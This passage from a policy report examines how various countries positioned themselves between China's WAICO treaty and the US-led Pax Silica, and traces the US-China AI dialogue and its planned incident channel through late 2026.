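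The main American restriction on these countries so far, the chip rule of November 2026, does not depend on WAICO membership. Of the five countries it names, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had signed the WAICO treaty, but Singapore and Thailand had not. A government that stayed out of WAICO to protect its chip supply would therefore not have been exempt from the rule.

### Thailand, Singapore, India and the Gulf

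Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, went to Shanghai, but Thailand was not on the August list. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that Anutin praised China's leadership in digital technology and promised to work with China and the international community. He proposed cooperation based on "Protection, Potential, and Prosperity", especially against cross-border crime and online scams. Thailand can work with China on these urgent problems without joining a new organization.

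Thailand had taken a similar position a year earlier. When a reporter at a UN forum on AI ethics asked about the divisions between the powers, Wisit Wisitsora-At, the top civil servant in Thailand's digital ministry, said the country would not take sides, according to The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025). Staying out of both Pax Silica and WAICO is consistent with that statement, but joining both, as Kazakhstan did, would be too.

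Singapore has explained its position most directly. In a parliamentary answer published by its Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the government confirmed that China had invited it to join WAICO and said it would consider the invitation. It added that ASEAN had no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica. Of ASEAN's 11 members, seven had signed the WAICO treaty by August, Singapore and the Philippines belonged to Pax Silica, and Thailand and Timor-Leste belonged to neither.

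Singapore helped found Pax Silica, but it has reason to be careful with China. In April 2026, according to Zhang, Chinese regulators blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI agent firm founded in China that had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Singapore markets itself as a neutral place to do business, but the decision showed that China may still claim authority over Chinese companies that move there.

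India did not sign the WAICO treaty, although it belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, both of which include several WAICO members. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026, the same month it hosted the global AI summit in New Delhi. India and China have a long-running border dispute, and both want to speak for developing countries. This rivalry probably explains India's absence better than any objection to the treaty's text. If India joined, it would strengthen a Chinese-led rival to its own diplomacy.

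The Gulf states are divided. Oman signed the WAICO treaty, while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica. The Emirates has the most to lose by displeasing the United States because its planned giant data centres depend on American chips. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the country's leading AI company, in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Oman has less to lose because its AI industry is smaller.

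EconoTimes counted a 38th founding member in November but did not name it. India, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates are prominent enough that a signature by any of them would probably have made the news.

### The American response

American officials object to binding international rules on AI but still take part in some meetings on the subject. In September 2025 the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. At the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026, the Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good. Tanner and colleagues report that, at home, the administration has favoured voluntary measures focused on security and on spreading the use of AI.

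The United States also offers AI to other countries through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025 and the Commerce Department runs. Groups of companies propose complete packages that include chips, data centres, models, security and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can then support the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. A health ministry could buy everything it needed from one group, much as it already can from Chinese companies.

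This programme could meet some of the demand behind WAICO, but it sells products, whereas Xi's July offers included free courses and a weather-warning system. It also operates alongside American export controls, so Indonesia could receive an American sales delegation promoting AI and still need an American licence for the chips.

The administration's reaction to WAICO itself has been more indirect. According to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, the State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of its AI Opportunity Statement, a separate American-led text, against "duplicative initiatives". The draft added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It did not name China or WAICO and had not been sent when The Next Web reported on it.

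Sending the letter would make governments see a greater risk of retaliation in joining. But the word "duplicative" does not fit well, because Pax Silica deals with supply chains and WAICO deals with training, suppliers and rules. Kazakhstan could reasonably reply that neither group offers what the other does.

Some American observers see WAICO as a reaction to Pax Silica. *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says WAICO "appears to be a response" to the American group. Pax Silica is unlikely to have prompted WAICO's creation, since Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica began. Competition with the American group may still have encouraged China to finish the treaty quickly.

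### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held an earlier round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks partly as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

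Trump and Xi agreed to try talks on AI again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry announced they would "hold dialogue between the two governments" on the subject. By July the two sides were planning a first session for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American delegation, according to Quartz (2026).

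Bessent already led trade negotiations with China, and the first session of the AI dialogue took place within them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places it in the eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States that September. Including AI in the trade negotiations gave the talks a senior leader and a regular schedule, but it also meant that either side could hold up progress on AI safety to get a concession on tariffs or other trade issues. Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to chip controls among the questions the governments still have to settle.

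During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the leaders formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American one says "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese one says "AI". CBS News reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the two governments will need to specify that an "SI incident" can involve an ordinary model.

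According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) on the news site ChinaTechNews, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the governments to use their next exchange to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

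The incident channel needs more detail before it can work. If an AI agent built on a Chinese model began attacking American hospitals, officials would need to know whom to call, how serious an attack must be to justify a warning, and what the other government should do next. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

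Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, three days after the new American chip rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump's opening remarks covered Iran, oil shipments, trade and American farmers. Xi asked for coordination on AI's security risks, and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", according to Xinhua. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that China's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Only Bessent has reported the agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

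At the start of December 2026, the dialogue has a name and has met at least once, but the promised alert channel has no published procedures. Both governments had announced another exchange for November, but neither Xinhua, in its account of the Shenzhen meeting, nor Bessent, in an interview afterwards, mentioned a separate session of experts. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to decide what happens to a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

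Mutual suspicion remains strong. In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Both sides therefore have a reason to talk about cyberattacks, but the Americans also have a reason to reveal little about how they test their own models. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that the governments might prefer to start with an easier subject, such as farm trade, and build trust from there.

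### Europe stays out of WAICO but keeps some contact

European governments have mostly shown their position through the agreements they sign. The only European signatories of the WAICO treaty are Belarus, Georgia, Russia and Serbia, none of which is in the EU. The EU has joined Pax Silica, and Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden have also joined individually.

The EU needs WAICO less than most developing countries do. It has its own research funding and training, and any company selling AI in Europe must follow the AI Act, wherever the company is based. But Tanner and colleagues report that the EU recently postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although the transparency rules took effect in August 2026. European officials who want other countries to copy the Act will find it harder to persuade them while its most demanding part is on hold.

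European governments have engaged with the Shanghai meetings mainly through France. In May 2024, Xi and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration in Paris on AI governance. Macron's special envoy for AI, Anne Bouverot, spoke at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Five months earlier, China had signed the statement of the Paris AI summit, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. But no EU head of government spoke at the opening of the 2026 Shanghai conference.

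A European government could go further without joining WAICO, because the treaty lets the Council admit non-member states as observers. French or German officials might then be able to follow discussions on technical standards without their governments paying dues or endorsing the results. They would learn early if members were preparing a standard that conflicted with European rules. China would gain too, because it could cite European observers as evidence that WAICO was not simply a group of governments friendly to it.

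### Engage, make a rival offer or wait

A 2025 editorial in *Nature* urged other countries to engage with China on AI governance. The best argument for engagement is that China has detailed rules for AI at home and its developers' models are used around the world. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group makes a narrower case in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the collection published after the July conference. She thinks AI safety may be one of the few subjects on which American and Chinese interests are beginning to overlap.

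This is a strong argument for talking to China, but it leaves open where those talks should happen. The incident channel could reduce the danger from a runaway model even if the United States sent no one to Shanghai. For a country such as Canada, which has no comparable channel, WAICO observer status or the UN's dialogue might be more useful. Engagement could also lend prestige to Chinese proposals without changing them, so it matters whether outsiders manage to amend a text or only attend.

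Lu and Winter-Levy recommend a rival offer instead. They argue that developing countries will choose whoever provides reliable infrastructure, useful applications and financing, and will ignore American complaints about China if the United States offers nothing better. Their evidence is mostly commercial:

- In Southeast Asia, Chinese cloud providers typically charge 20 to 40 per cent less than American ones.
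- DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets in the weeks after its release.
- Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly support 119 languages and dialects, compared with 12 for Meta's Llama 4.
- The US Export-Import Bank authorized $8.4 billion in 2024, while the World Bank authorized $117.5 billion.

The price difference is the most persuasive of these, because a ministry with a fixed budget would notice it immediately. Downloads in the first weeks partly reflect curiosity, and Lu and Winter-Levy doubt that the Chinese models are as good in all those languages as the numbers suggest. They also report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own 59 per cent of the world's largest-scale data-centre capacity. So in mid-2025 the United States was well ahead in infrastructure but at risk of being undercut on price.

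Lu and Winter-Levy would concentrate American money on Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. In return, the United States would ask for limited commitments, such as securing data centres, enforcing export controls, and removing Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. It would not ask these countries to cut their technology ties with China. Lu and Winter-Levy warn that a country that insists on exclusive partners may be left with small ones, such as Costa Rica or Uruguay.

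A year later, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya had signed the WAICO treaty and India had joined Pax Silica. These decisions do not show that the advice was wrong, since three of the five countries that Lu and Winter-Levy consider most important wanted something that China was offering. But the United States could lose its influence in those three if the State Department sent its letter and meant its demand that countries choose.

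Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that she will not be convinced WAICO is gaining real support until "a broader range of countries" signs. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies were not very successful. But she finds WAICO a more attractive offer than most, because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules written by institutions they had no part in building.

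There were 29 signatories when Schaefer wrote, and the number has since grown by about a third, but the group has become only slightly more varied. Brunei, Dominica, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam resemble the founders in region, income or politics. Only Georgia stands out, because of its long-standing ties to European institutions. A signature from Singapore, India or an OECD member would come closer to meeting Schaefer's test than eight more states like those that joined in July.
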